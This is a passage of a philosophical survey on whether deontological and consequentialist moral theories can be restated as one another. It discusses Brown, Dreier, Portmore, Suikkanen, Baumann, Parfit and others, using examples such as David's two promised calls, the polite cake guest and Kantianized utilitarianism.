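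Howard instead considers subjective consequentialism, which assesses acts by the outcomes the agent expects. In one example, aliens are about to destroy the world, and Lois Lane has enough battery for one phone call. She doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. She puts the value of Superman's arrival at 10 and Clark's at 1, and is 99% sure that whichever of them she calls is the one who will come. Calling Superman then has an expected value of 9.91 and calling Clark 1.09, although the same man would turn up. Lois can therefore value two outcomes differently even when they are the same event.

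Howard applies this to a case in which Hans, Franz and Jens can each prevent the other two from killing someone by killing someone himself. For Hans, "I kill" is a different outcome from "Hans kills", and only Hans can have the first-person thought about Hans. A single ranking can then place every "I kill" outcome below every outcome in which two other people kill. On this ranking, all three must refrain, and their obligations don't conflict because the outcome that is terrible in Hans's choice never appears in the others' choices. You must also prevent your own revenge killing before a killing by someone else, since "I kill" ranks below "someone else kills".

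Agent neutrality applies only when two agents face the same outcomes. Brown admits that it would rule nothing out if no two people could ever choose the same world, and Howard's private outcomes create much the same situation. The drawback is that a killing becomes worse when the killer thinks of it as his own. Howard agrees that this is puzzling and argues only that it is coherent. A person already convinced of both consequentialism and constraints might accept it as a discovery, but it gives nobody else much reason to accept either. Howard's theory also concerns what people should do given their expectations, while Brown's theorem concerns which acts are right given what would actually happen.

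### Moral dilemmas

A theory with absolute prohibitions can leave someone with no permitted act. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of David, who has promised to call his wife at exactly 5 p.m. and has forgetfully promised to call a friend at the same time. If breaking a promise is always wrong, then it is wrong for him to call his wife, to call his friend or to call neither. Peter Vallentyne calls this a prohibition dilemma. A rightness function can't directly represent an obligation dilemma, in which David is required to make each call even though he can't make both.

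A complete ranking of finitely many outcomes always has at least one top-ranked outcome, so it can't produce a prohibition dilemma. Even utilitarianism can produce one when there are infinitely many options. In Portmore's example, God promises to make total utility equal to whatever natural number you name. Whatever number you name, a larger one would have been better, so you act wrongly. Dilemmas like David's, though, involve only a few options.

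Brown thinks it is good news for consequentialism that it rules out moral dilemmas, because this shows that the view has some content. He also finds dilemmas implausible, as Dreier does. A consequentializer who wants to copy a theory that allows dilemmas has to change either the ranking of outcomes or the rule that connects that ranking to permissibility.

One option is to leave some outcomes unranked and permit an act only if its outcome is at least as good as every alternative. If neither of David's calls is at least as good as the other, he may not make either. Dreier objects that when neither of two acts is better, it is hard to see why both should be wrong. Brown imagines promising to show you one of the very most impressive sights in Britain and taking you to Salisbury Cathedral. If Stonehenge is not more impressive than the cathedral, you can't complain, even if the two can't be compared.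 Likewise, if no alternative is better than an outcome, that outcome is one of the best, and a consequentialist ought to permit the act that produces it.

Suikkanen points out that Dreier is objecting to prohibition dilemmas themselves, so the objection doesn't show that the copy is a bad one. He worries instead that the copy implies dilemmas where there are none. Suppose that keeping promises and avoiding harm are incomparable values, and that you have promised to meet a friend at a café. A demon then tells you that if you go, she will suffer twenty years of excruciating pain. The copy implies that this is a dilemma, but even people who believe in dilemmas would say that you should stay at home.

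Martin Peterson has proposed a cyclic ranking, in which each option ranks below another, so that none is best. But with only two options, each would have to rank below the other. Such a relation is probably not a ranking of better and worse.

Suikkanen finds that other strategies also put dilemmas in the wrong places.

| Change to consequentialism | Why no act is permitted | Where it goes wrong |
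|---|---|---|
| An outcome must reach a fixed standard | No outcome is good enough | Letting go of a button will break Timothy's arm, and holding it down will kill five billion people. Both may fall below the standard, but you should obviously let go |
| The best outcome must win by a clear margin, say 15% | No outcome is far enough ahead | You may not buy any of several equally good chocolate bars |
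| An act must come first on several rankings, one for each person affected | Different acts come first | You may not buy either of two brands of soap, because each purchase is better for a different manufacturer |
| The ranking depends on what the agent actually does | Whatever the agent does, the alternative ranks higher | If only actual people's preferences count, David's case may not be a dilemma |
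| Impossible acts count as options | An impossible act ranks above all the possible ones | Nearly every choice is a dilemma, since there is nearly always something better that nobody can do |

The fourth strategy comes from Portmore, who illustrates it with an example from an early draft of Brown's paper. A couple want a child who, if born, would strongly prefer not to exist. If they have the child, its preferences count and they should not have had it. If they don't, only their own preferences count and they should have had it. In David's case, however, the same people will exist with the same preferences whichever call he makes, so the ranking doesn't change.

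Talbot (2020) defends the last strategy in *Why Impossible Options Are Better* and argues that the others are inadequate. In David's case, the impossible act of calling both people at once would rank highest, so everything he can do is wrong. Talbot thinks we should also consider how wrong each act is and what people ought to do if they are going to act wrongly, which a list of permitted acts leaves out. Suikkanen considers limiting the impossible options to cases in which the agent is to blame for the impossibility, as David is. This would exclude one of the clearest moral dilemmas, Sophie's choice, in which someone else forces a mother to decide which of her children will die.

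A consequentializer can get all the verdicts right by adding assumptions. For example, she can stipulate that promises and harms are incomparable in exactly the cases that seem to be dilemmas. Suikkanen accepts that this gives her an extensionally equivalent theory, but he objects that nothing supports the stipulation except the intuitions it was designed to match. This objection does not refute the equivalence thesis, which requires only that a counterpart exist. However, the translation does not explain which choices are dilemmas, as a consequentializer might have hoped it would.

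### Dominance and the other options

Some ordinary moral views violate Dominance. Satisficing theories, for example, require only that an outcome be good enough. Brown uses one on which an act is right if and only if it produces at least 80% as much total well-being as the best alternative.

| Choice | Well-being of the three worlds | Minimum required | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 |
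| 2 | 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

In the first choice, the world with 100 is right and the world with 80 is wrong. Dominance therefore implies that the world with 80 is wrong whenever the world with 100 is available, yet it is permitted in the second choice. Neither world has changed, but a world with 60 has replaced the world with 120, which lowers the minimum.

Theories with agent-centred options, including Schefflerian utilitarianism, can also violate dominance. In the tablet case, Schefflerian utilitarianism permitted taking both tablets and forbade the wasteful act of giving one away and throwing the other away. If you no longer have the option of giving one to each stranger, taking both still has the higher adjusted total, by 100 to 10, but the wasteful act does more for others, by 10 to 0. Neither act beats the other on both rankings, so both are permitted. This seems right, because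 giving only one tablet away is wasteful only when you could have given both. But the same act is then wrong in one choice and permitted in the other, even though you could take both tablets in either case.

A consequentialist can copy both theories if she gives up completeness and permits any act whose outcome no alternative outranks. For the satisficing theory, she can say that one world outranks another if and only if 0.8 times its well-being exceeds the other's. Then 120 outranks 80, since 0.8 × 120 is 96, but 100 doesn't, since 0.8 × 100 is only 80. Bringing about the world with 80 is therefore forbidden in the first choice and permitted in the second.

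Brown's reply again requires a unique ranking. If two worlds contain the same well-being, the satisficing theory treats them alike whether we call them equally good or incomparable, so more than one incomplete ranking fits its verdicts. We could rule this out only by saying that no two different worlds are equally good, which Brown finds unattractive. As with agent-relative rankings, the objection doesn't affect a consequentializer who wants only some ranking that gives the right verdicts, not a unique one.

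Incomplete rankings don't help with an example of Amartya Sen's that Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, discuss. A host offers you cake, and politeness forbids taking the biggest slice. Then

R({big, medium, small}) = {medium, small}

R({medium, small}) = {small}.

The medium slice is permitted only if a bigger one is on offer. This violates dominance, because the small and medium slices are both right when the big one is available, but only the small one is right when it isn't. No ranking of the three slices, even an incomplete one, gives both verdicts. To make the medium slice wrong when the big one is missing, the small slice must outrank it, and then the medium slice is wrong whenever the small one is available, even if the big one is too.

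### What may an outcome include?

An obvious reply is that the polite guest cares about more than the size of the slice. Taking a medium slice is greedy if it is the biggest on the plate but not if a bigger one remains. If these are different outcomes, we can rank taking the biggest slice below everything else and leave the rest tied. Consequentialists seem entitled to do this if they include in an act's outcome everything that would be true if the agent performed it, because that includes the fact that the guest took the biggest slice.

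But if outcomes record what else was available, no outcome appears in two different choices, so dominance has no cases to apply to. Brown rules this out by assuming that any finite set of worlds could be a choice. He also objects that if the ranking of worlds depends on which alternatives are available, many rankings will fit the same verdicts, just as when it depended on the agent.

Dietrich and List have a more basic objection. If we build the whole context of a choice into the description of each option, we can represent any rightness function. No option then recurs, so if there are no dilemmas, we can score every permitted option 1 and every forbidden option 0, and tell people to maximize the score. This works as well for a theory that permits lying only on Tuesdays as it does for Kant's. In a dilemma, every option is forbidden, so all of them would score 0 and tie for first place. Theories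 with dilemmas therefore need a relation that isn't a complete ranking. In each case, the relation only restates which options the theory counts as right.

Consequentializers must therefore choose how much an outcome can include. If it can include the whole context, every theory has a consequentialist counterpart in this thin sense, but we learn nothing about morality from that. If it can't include the agent's other options at all, some reasonable theories, including a rule of good manners that most people accept, have no counterpart.

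Dietrich and List think the description of an option should contain whatever belongs to its consequences, but not the other available options, which belong to the context. They count a theory as consequentialist if the only properties that matter are ones an option has regardless of context. Politeness and satisficing are then both non-consequentialist, because whether a slice is the biggest, or an option is at least 0.8 times as good as the best alternative, depends on what else is available. This is a clear way to classify theories, but a consequentializer could fairly ask why having been greedy isn't a consequence of taking the biggest slice.

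Broome proposed a less restrictive limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991), in response to a similar problem in decision theory, where any set of preferences can be made to look consistent if we may distinguish outcomes however we like. He would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Dreier's account of agent-relative value suggests a similar test. According to Suikkanen, Dreier explains such value in terms of what it is fitting for an agent to value, so a feature could count as part of an outcome only if it would be fitting for someone to care about it.

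The cake example passes this test, since a guest can reasonably prefer not to have been greedy. Satisficing seems to fail it. Imagined worlds can have the same well-being of 80 and differ only in that the agent could have produced 120 in the first and at most 100 in the second. The satisficer forbids choosing the first and permits choosing the second. But it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the second, except that nobody acted wrongly in it. A satisficer who wants a consequentialist counterpart would have to use an incomplete ranking.

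An agent's reasons for acting are harder to accommodate in such a restatement. Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, borrows Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee, but not for a decent person's reasons. A virtuous customer pays because she owes the money. On Hurley's reading of Aristotle, both do the just thing, but only she acts justly, and this is a verdict on the act itself. If the outcome is only that someone has paid for coffee, the consequentialist counterpart does not capture that verdict. If the outcome includes the agent's reasons, Hurley argues, the counterpart merely reproduces the original theory.

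A consequentializer can deny that "acting justly" is a deontic verdict and say that the gangster did what was required and has a bad character. Hurley anticipates this reply and rejects it. But even if he is right that "acting justly" is a deontic verdict, caring about why people act as they do seems fitting, so their reasons could count as part of the outcome under Broome's limit. That wouldn't satisfy Hurley, who thinks a consequentialist theory has to do more than match the verdicts.

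Broome's limit also has to exclude wrongness itself as a reason to prefer one outcome to another. If the fact that an act is wrong could make it rational to prefer an outcome without it, every difference in verdicts would justify distinguishing the outcomes, and we could again rank them with just ones and zeros. A consequentializer therefore has to find something else that makes the preference rational, such as the guest's greed. She may be able to do that for many theories, but she would have to show it for each one, because a general recipe for converting verdicts into rankings can't establish it.

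## Can consequentialist theories be restated as deontological ones?

A consequentializer keeps the consequentialist's right-maker and adjusts the ranking of outcomes until the verdicts match those of a non-consequentialist theory. Deontologizing utilitarianism means keeping its verdicts and replacing its right-maker. On the resulting theory, Abe still ought to break his promise in order to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, but the better outcome isn't what makes this right. The corresponding equivalence thesis is that every plausible consequentialist theory has a non-consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdict on every possible act.

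Calling a restatement of utilitarianism "deontological" is slightly misleading because, unlike a deontological theory, it never forbids bringing about the best outcome. It is non-consequentialist only in its account of why acts are right.

Philosophers proposed deontologizing mainly as a reply to consequentializing, and they worked it out in less detail. *Going Algorithmic* assembles their suggestions into two steps. The first replaces the consequentialist's ranking of outcomes with directives to do the acts that lead to the preferred outcomes, but the directives don't mention the outcomes. The second adds a claim about what makes those acts right.

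### Ranking acts instead of outcomes

One way to begin the restatement is to rank the acts themselves. In *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, Hurley takes whatever the consequentialist thinks makes one outcome better than another and treats it as a reason that makes one act better than another. The best act is the one that good reasons decisively support, and the agent ought to do it. His example is rational egoism, on which people ought to bring about the outcome that is best for themselves. Restated, the theory is that people ought to do what they have decisive reason to do, and that they have decisive reason to do what is best for themselves.

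Baumann objects that many deontologists wouldn't recognize the result, because they deny that duties depend on a ranking of anything. The egoist example also has a problem, because a consequentialist can accept everything the restated egoist says, as Hurley grants. If reasons make the act right and its outcome provides those reasons, the outcome still indirectly makes the act right. Hurley's framework gives the two sides a neutral way to state their disagreement, but it doesn't by itself provide a non-consequentialist account of what makes acts right.

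### A list of dos and don'ts

In *Consequentialism's Double-Edged Sword* (2010), Sachs turns each verdict of the target theory into one instruction on a list, without using a ranking. If it is impermissible to kill Jones, the list includes "DON'T kill Jones." The list therefore matches the theory's verdicts, and nothing on it concerns outcomes. Sachs argues that whatever attracts people to consequentialism is probably available to its rivals too, and his argument requires only that such a list exist.

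Shelly Kagan, discussing a similar procedure in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), called the result a shopping list. One problem is that moral principles shouldn't name individuals such as Jones. Kagan's technical fix is to write "in situations of type 1 do A, of type 2 do B", describing each type so fully that only one situation fits it. But since extensional equivalence covers every possible case, the list would still be endless, and nobody could work out the next entry from the earlier ones.

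Baumann tries to shorten the list by merging entries. If the target theory never requires a certain type of act, one general prohibition can replace all the entries about it. His example is torturing innocent people for the sake of torture. Even this example is doubtful for classical utilitarianism, which would require the torture if a large enough crowd enjoyed watching it. Merging won't work for lying or promise-breaking, which consequentialist theories often require.

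### Borrowing from deontologists

Baumann considers two ways in which deontologists already make exceptions to general rules. One is the doctrine of double effect, which holds, roughly, that an act that would be wrong if the agent intended a harm, as an end or as a means, can be right if the agent merely foresees it. When utilitarianism requires killing one person to save five, a deontologizer can then keep a general prohibition on killing by describing the act as saving five people, with one death as a side effect.

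The deontologizer can appeal to double effect when someone steers a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. The appeal fails in the footbridge case, where the trolley can be stopped only by pushing a large man into its path. Utilitarianism requires pushing him and double effect forbids it, because his body is the means of stopping the trolley. The deontologizer might reply that the person pushing him intends only to put something heavy on the track and merely foresees his death, but a doctrine that accepted this excuse would forbid very little. Double effect therefore can't reproduce utilitarian verdicts in many of the cases over which deontologists and utilitarians disagree.

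The other device comes from W. D. Ross, who introduced prima facie duties in 1930. A prima facie duty is one that a person ought to fulfil unless a weightier duty conflicts with it, and it still has some moral weight when it is overridden. The deontologizer can accept a general duty to keep promises and say that another duty outweighs it whenever utilitarianism requires breaking a promise. For Abe, the weightier duty might be to spare two other people a disappointment.

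The difficulty is in setting the weights. Let H be the total happiness an act would produce, and suppose that having promised adds a fixed weight *w* in favour of keeping the promise. Keeping it is then a duty whenever

H(keep) + *w* > H(break).

Suppose the deontological copy of utilitarianism adds a weight *w* to keeping a promise. If *w* is 5, and keeping the promise would produce 10 units of happiness and breaking it 12, the copy requires keeping it, by 15 to 12, while utilitarianism requires breaking it. A smaller positive *w* still gives the wrong verdict when the two happiness totals are closer. Only *w* = 0 matches utilitarianism in every case, but promises then have no weight of their own, which Ross would have rejected. The deontologizer could vary *w* from case to case, but if she chose each value by looking up the utilitarian's verdict, her theory would again be just a list, this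 time of weights.

Baumann is more optimistic about these devices, though he concedes that the finished theories may be much less systematic than traditional ones.

### Kantianizing utilitarianism

Even a short, general list of directives wouldn't explain why the acts on it are right. Portmore suggested how to add an explanation. His Kantian has one fundamental principle, that an act is permissible if and only if it treats humanity as an end in itself and never simply as a means. To "Kantianize" another theory, we take whatever is relevant under that theory to whether an act is right, and insist that it is relevant to whether the act treats humanity as an end. For utilitarianism, we say that people treat humanity as an end if and only if they give equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximizing total utility.

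The two theories then require the same acts for different reasons.

| Case | Required act | Utilitarian's reason | Kantianized reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe can prevent two broken promises by breaking his own | Break it | One person is let down instead of two | Keeping it would give the other two people's interests too little weight |
| A surgeon can save five patients by killing one | Operate | One person dies instead of five | Refusing would give the five patients' lives too little weight |
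| Someone with a severe headache could give their last aspirin to a stranger with a mild one | Take the aspirin | There is less pain overall | Giving it away would give the agent's own pain too little weight |

Most Kantians would reject the second row and say that the surgeon uses the healthy patient merely as a means. The Kantianizer can reply that the patient's life counted for as much as each of the other five lives, which together outweighed it.

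Kant's writing offers some basis for restating consequentialism as a deontological theory. In *Kant and utilitarianism*, Hare discusses a passage where Kant writes that other people's ends must be, as far as possible, my ends too. Hare takes this to mean that I must treat whatever other people will for its own sake as an end of mine. Someone who did this for everybody equally would often have to weigh one person's ends against another's, much as a utilitarian does. But the passage is about "meritorious" duties to help others, so it is weak evidence that Kant would let such duties override the prohibition on killing.

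Baumann also acknowledges a worry that the deontological version depends on the consequentialist theory it restates. Here, nobody could tell whether an act treats humanity as an end without first working out which act maximizes utility.

### A recipe for any right-maker

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalizes Portmore's example into a method that doesn't need a list. Suppose that, on the target theory, acts are right because they have feature G. We choose another feature, F, and assume that an act has F if and only if it has G. On the new theory, acts are right because they have F.

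If that assumption holds in every possible world, the two theories are extensionally equivalent. A believer who thinks God wills us to maximize pleasure already has a theory of this form, with "accords with God's will" as F. We could likewise give Kantianism a religious counterpart by assuming that God wills us to show proper respect for humanity.

This recipe goes further than consequentializing in one respect. Unlike a consequentialist counterpart, a Kantian one needs no ranking, so it can match theories with moral dilemmas or satisficing, whose verdicts may not fit a ranking. If the target theory permits any act that produces at least 80% of the best available total, the Kantianizer says that producing that much is enough to treat humanity as an end. If the theory forbids both of David's phone calls and calling nobody, she says that each choice fails to treat someone as an end.

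The recipe works only if F is vague enough to fit whatever verdicts the target theory gives. Baumann gives a counterexample to Portmore's view that almost any fundamental principle would do. On one possible theory, acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, and the theory specifies who those people are. Utilitarianism sometimes requires an act that makes one of them suffer for the greater benefit of outsiders. No added assumption can make that act benefit the chosen people, so this theory can't match utilitarianism's verdicts.

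A Kantian could use the same point against Portmore's example. If treating humanity as an end already rules out pushing the man off the footbridge, Kantianizing utilitarianism fails just as the theory about the chosen people does. If the principle rules out nothing until someone adds the assumption about utility, the restatement succeeds, but the assumption alone decides every case. Consequentialism is open to a similar complaint, since "has the highest-ranked outcome" also fits a great many sets of verdicts until someone ranks the outcomes.

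### Contractualizing

In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Suikkanen, in *Ethical Theories as Methods of Ethics*, argues that contractualism is as flexible as consequentialism. On his account, contractualists compare moral codes by the objections that individuals could make to living under them. The code that faces the weakest objections determines which acts are right.

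The contractualizer adjusts what counts as a burden and how strong an objection it supports. If the target theory forbids typing thank-you notes, she says that receiving a typed one is enough of a burden to justify rejecting any code that allows it. To copy a constraint, she can say that killing someone is a terrible burden for the killer. Suppose Ann could kill a bystander to stop Ben from killing five people. Ann's objection to a code that requires her to kill must then be stronger than any of the five people's objections to a code that doesn't.

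Utilitarianism is harder to restate in Scanlon's terms, because he compares individuals' objections one at a time and doesn't add them up. Suppose that under one code three people would each have a well-being of 6, and under a second code two of them would have 10 and the third would have 0. The third person would lose 6 under the second code, and each of the others would lose only 4 under the first, so the strongest objection is to the second code, even though its total well-being is higher.

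Suikkanen suggests two changes. One lets people pool their objections and counts only those about happiness. The other, which draws on John Harsanyi, has people object before they know whose life they will lead, with an equal chance of each. Everyone's expected well-being is then 18/3 = 6 under the first code and 20/3 ≈ 6.7 under the second, so everyone prefers the code with the higher total.

However, the code that makes people happiest overall needn't permit the same acts as classical utilitarianism. It might instil a firm habit of keeping promises, because people with that habit do better in the long run. It would then require Abe to keep his promise even when breaking it would produce more happiness. To match the classical theory, the contractualizer would have to consider objections to individual acts rather than to codes. Suikkanen notes that "act-contractualism" exists, though he doesn't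 develop it.

### Parfit's mountain

All of these recipes build a counterpart to fit verdicts that someone has already chosen. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), instead tried to show that the best versions of Kantianism, contractualism and consequentialism lead to the same principles because of what each of them claims. The consequentialism he had in mind was rule-consequentialism, which judges acts by the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Baumann outlines the argument in an article in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2018). Its main steps are roughly these:

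1. According to the best version of Kantianism, people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
2. Everyone has reasons to want whatever outcome is best from an impartial point of view, and so to will the principles that would make things go best.
3. Nobody has other reasons that decisively outweigh these, so everyone could rationally will those principles.
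4. There are no other principles that everyone could rationally will, so Kantianism implies rule-consequentialism.
5. The same principles are very likely the ones that nobody could reasonably reject, so contractualists should accept them too.

In Portmore's example, the link between treating humanity as an end and maximizing utility is an assumption chosen to produce utilitarian verdicts. Parfit's link instead depends on claims about what people have reason to want, which could be false. He also argues for a single set of principles, whereas a Kantianizer can produce a different theory for each target theory. Parfit compared Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. Suikkanen remarks that if his own argument is right, consequentialists and contractualists can climb every mountain together.

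Parfit's argument doesn't show that act-utilitarianism has a Kantian counterpart. If everyone accepted a principle that let surgeons kill patients for their organs, people might be afraid to go to hospital. All three of Parfit's theories could therefore forbid such an operation even when act-utilitarianism requires it.

Critics including Michael Otsuka and Kieran Setiya have challenged Parfit's claims about impartial reasons. Suppose that things would go best if everyone accepted a principle of using scarce medicine to save as many lives as possible, and that a father knows his daughter would die as a result. Parfit needs to show only that the father could rationally will this principle, not that he must. But if the father's reasons to want his daughter to live are decisive, he couldn't rationally will it, and the argument fails at the third step. Baumann grants the convergence for the sake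 of argument, but objects that the three traditions would still disagree about why the shared principles are correct.

### Is everyone a Kantian too?

Some philosophers have concluded from consequentializing that every plausible moral theory is a form of consequentialism. Jennie Louise wrote in 2004 that "we are now all under the consequentialist umbrella." Portmore replied that the same reasoning would also count everyone as a supporter of several other kinds of theory. If Kant's theory is consequentialist because it has a consequentialist counterpart, then utilitarianism is Kantian because it has a Kantian counterpart, and both are contractualist because they can be contractualized.

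Portmore finds it absurd that everyone could be a consequentialist, a Kantian and a contractualist at once, because these are rival theories with different fundamental principles. A utilitarian would have to say that the surgeon's operation is right ultimately because of its outcome and also ultimately because it treats humanity as an end. The gaps in the deontologizing recipes do little to save Louise's conclusion, since consequentializing has gaps of its own. Dreier, however, can accept that everyone holds all three theories, and he has no objection to deontologizing, because he thinks a theory and its counterpart differ only in wording.

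## If the verdicts are the same, is it the same theory?

Suppose a consequentializer's theory matches the deontologist's verdicts about what anyone ought to do in every case. Both theories forbid Abe to break his promise. The deontologist's forbids it because Abe gave his word, while the consequentializer's forbids it because the outcome in which Abe breaks his promise ranks lower, relative to him.

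Philosophers disagree about whether a deontologist and a consequentialist who reach all the same verdicts hold the same theory. Jennie Louise thinks the deontologist turns out to be a consequentialist. Brown warns that if every theory turned out to be consequentialist, consequentialism would be empty. Dreier thinks the two hold the same theory and put it in different words. Portmore, Dietrich and List, and Baumann think they hold rival theories, and that we can't use the verdicts to determine which is correct.

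### The red house and its blue replica

Building a consequentialist copy of a deontologist's theory does not change the original. Brown compares this to hiring someone to paint your red house blue and having him build a blue copy of it instead. The painter hasn't done his job, because your house is still red. The copied theory includes a ranking of outcomes, which the deontologist may reject or have no opinion about, even though she accepts every verdict that follows from the ranking.

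A consequentializer can repair the argument using Brown's definition of "the good" as whatever people ought to maximize. The definition has to mean that maximizing the good is both necessary and sufficient for acting rightly, because necessity alone is too weak. Every act maximizes the number of integers, since no act can change it, but nobody wants to call that number the good. The repaired argument runs as follows.

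1. The deontologist and her counterpart count the same acts as right.
2. On the counterpart theory, an act is right if and only if it maximizes a certain thing, G.
3. So the deontologist's theory also implies that an act is right if and only if it maximizes G.
4. "The good" means whatever meets that condition.
5. So the deontologist's theory implies that an act is right if and only if it maximizes the good.

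The steps follow, but the conclusion is weaker than Louise's claim that we are all under the consequentialist umbrella. It makes the deontologist a consequentialist only in Brown's extensional sense, which leaves out the word "because". The deontologist can accept line 5 and add that Abe's act is right because he gave his word, and that a philosopher worked out G afterwards from facts like that one, so she is still not a consequentialist on the fuller definition.

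According to *Going Algorithmic*, philosophers who count everyone as a consequentialist rarely argue for this further step. They tend to treat the conclusion as a description of what consequentializing does. Baumann suggests that they could appeal to Martin Peterson's view that a moral theory is a device for attaching deontic labels to acts. If a theory were only that, line 5 would be all there is to being a consequentialist.

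### Is consequentialism then empty?

Defining "the good" this way is also a problem for consequentialists. If every set of verdicts fits some ranking, the claim that right acts maximize the good seems to rule nothing out. Brown compares it to the claim that an act is right if and only if it is right. His worry is about consequentialism as a family of theories. A theory in that family with its own ranking, such as classical utilitarianism, still implies that Abe should break his promise.

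Brown answers that the worry never arises, because his theorem shows that some theories have no consequentialist counterpart. Another answer, which works even if he is wrong, is that people can deny a claim that fits any set of verdicts. "Right acts are right because God wills them" fits any verdicts, since God might will anything, but atheists reject it. The deontologist likewise rejects the claim that Abe's act is right because of how its outcome ranks.

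Baumann thinks the umbrella view and the emptiness view both mistakenly treat a moral theory as only a list of verdicts, when it also explains those verdicts. He adds that if being able to fit any set of verdicts made a family of theories empty, deontologizing would make deontology empty too.

### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Dreier also leaves explanation out, but he gives a reason for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument roughly like this:

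1. Every plausible non-consequentialist theory has an act-consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible world.
2. If two such theories give the same verdicts in every possible world, they are notational variants of each other.
3. If every plausible theory has both a consequentialist and a non-consequentialist wording, the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant.
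4. So the distinction is unimportant.

Even if every plausible theory has a counterpart, it takes a further argument to show that they are notational variants. The usual comparison is with temperature. A cook who says that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius doesn't disagree with one who says that it boils at 212 degrees Fahrenheit, because both numbers refer to the same average energy of the water's molecules. Dreier thinks "has the highest-ranked outcome" and "shows proper respect for humanity" could be two labels for one thing in the same way. In his view, the "active ingredients" are what matter. These are the movements of the molecules in the cooks' case and, in Abe's, the features of the outcome, including his own act, that contribute to the verdict.

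Dreier's general principle is the Extensionality Thesis, the claim that "nothing but extension matters in a moral view", where a theory's extension is its set of verdicts. Its name is easy to confuse with that of the Extensional Equivalence Thesis, which is only the claim that every deontological theory has a counterpart. Someone can accept the second thesis and still think that a deontological theory and its counterpart are different theories.

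One of Dreier's examples, which Schroeder quotes, concerns John Rawls. Rawls held that equality doesn't make an outcome good, but does help make it right to bring that outcome about. Suppose Rawls and a consequentialist are advising a government on two tax policies, one of which would leave people more equal. Rawls counts the equality directly in favour of that policy, while the consequentialist counts it in favour because it makes the outcome better. If they give it the same weight, Dreier says, they would soon realize that they had nothing to argue about. Schroeder finds this plausible.

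But the example supports something weaker than the Extensionality Thesis. Rawls and the consequentialist agree on the verdict and on how much equality counts towards it, so they differ only over a label. A utilitarian and a believer who thinks God wills us to maximize pleasure also agree on every verdict, but they disagree about which fact the verdicts depend on. We can therefore accept that the dispute about equality is verbal without accepting that the dispute between the utilitarian and the believer is.

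Dreier has a deeper reason, which he takes from Philippa Foot. He suspects that we have no notion of a good state of affairs that is independent of our ideas about what to choose. If that is right, "Abe should keep his promise because that outcome is best" adds nothing to "Abe should keep his promise". A. C. Ewing claimed something stronger in 1939, that "the good" simply *means* what ought to be brought into existence, other things being equal. On Ewing's view, a deontologist who says it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome is misusing the word "best". Dreier says only that whatever notion of a good state of affairs we have is too thin to separate from our notion of what to choose, and he calls this a hunch.

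### Goodness as one consideration among several

Schroeder replies that many deontologists already use "good" more narrowly than that. He borrows a simple theory described by Robert Nozick, on which people should maximize the happiness of all living beings but never use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can trade one creature's happiness off against another's, but the constraint only sorts acts into those that break it and those that don't. Someone who holds this theory therefore has a reason to say that only happiness makes outcomes good, and that the constraint limits how we may pursue it. On that view, the best outcome may be one that nobody is allowed to bring about.

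Schroeder also sees some potential in the idea that goodness bears on attitudes such as hope and regret, as well as on choices. Abe might keep his promise and still regret that Bert and Carl broke theirs. His regret makes sense if it would have been better if they had kept theirs, even though he was right not to break his own promise to make them do so.

This shows that the deontologist has a good reason to talk as she does, but not yet that her counterpart disagrees with her. The consequentialist copy of an absolute constraint, which gives the agent's own broken promises lexical priority, separates the two considerations just as sharply as the original does. If the only remaining question is whether to count those broken promises as part of an outcome's badness, we are back to the argument about equality. The two really disagree only if the consequentialist says something about those broken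 promises that the deontologist denies.

### The direction of explanation

The deontologist may deny that the ranking explains anything. Two facts can hold in exactly the same possible worlds even though only one of them explains the other. For example, the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, but the sentence is true because snow is white, not the other way around. Philosophers call this one-way relation grounding.

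Baumann uses grounding to answer a natural argument for Dreier's view. Suppose that in every possible world, an act treats people as ends if and only if it has the highest-ranked outcome. This would be a strange coincidence if the two features were separate, so perhaps they are one feature described in two ways. Baumann replies that the Kantian and the consequentialist can both accept the "if and only if" and still disagree about whether an act is right because it treats people as ends or because its outcome ranks highest.

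Dreier answers by consequentializing the explanation as well. If the Kantian says that an act is wrong because it shows disrespect for someone, the consequentialist can say that it is wrong because having shown disrespect is one of its bad consequences. If "bad consequence" only means something that counts against choosing the act, the Kantian doesn't need to deny this.

Whether this works depends on what the consequentialist means by the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Both theorists might begin with the sixth person's value and conclude that you must not kill.

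- **Kantian:** you must respect this person, so it is wrong to kill them.
- **Consequentialist:** you must respect this person, so you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill them, so it is wrong to kill them.

They disagree only about the middle step. Dreier would say that it explains nothing, while Portmore and other earnest consequentializers think it is what makes killing wrong.

We seem able to judge what someone ought to prefer without judging what they ought to do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and your child is in the smaller group. You might think that Sergio ought to rescue the larger group, but that you ought to prefer that he rescue the group with your child. You have no choice to make, so your judgment about what to prefer can't be a judgment about what you should do. If a ranking of outcomes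 records judgments of this kind, it contains more than the verdicts do, and the Kantian can disagree with it.

### A status that nobody can promote

Frances Kamm explains constraints by appeal to inviolability, the status of a being whom it is impermissible to violate in certain ways. Schroeder points out that our actions can't affect whether people have this status. A murderer violates his victim, but she was inviolable all along, which is why it was wrong to kill her. So when Kamm says that you may not kill one person to prevent five killings, she can't mean that refusing will produce more inviolability.

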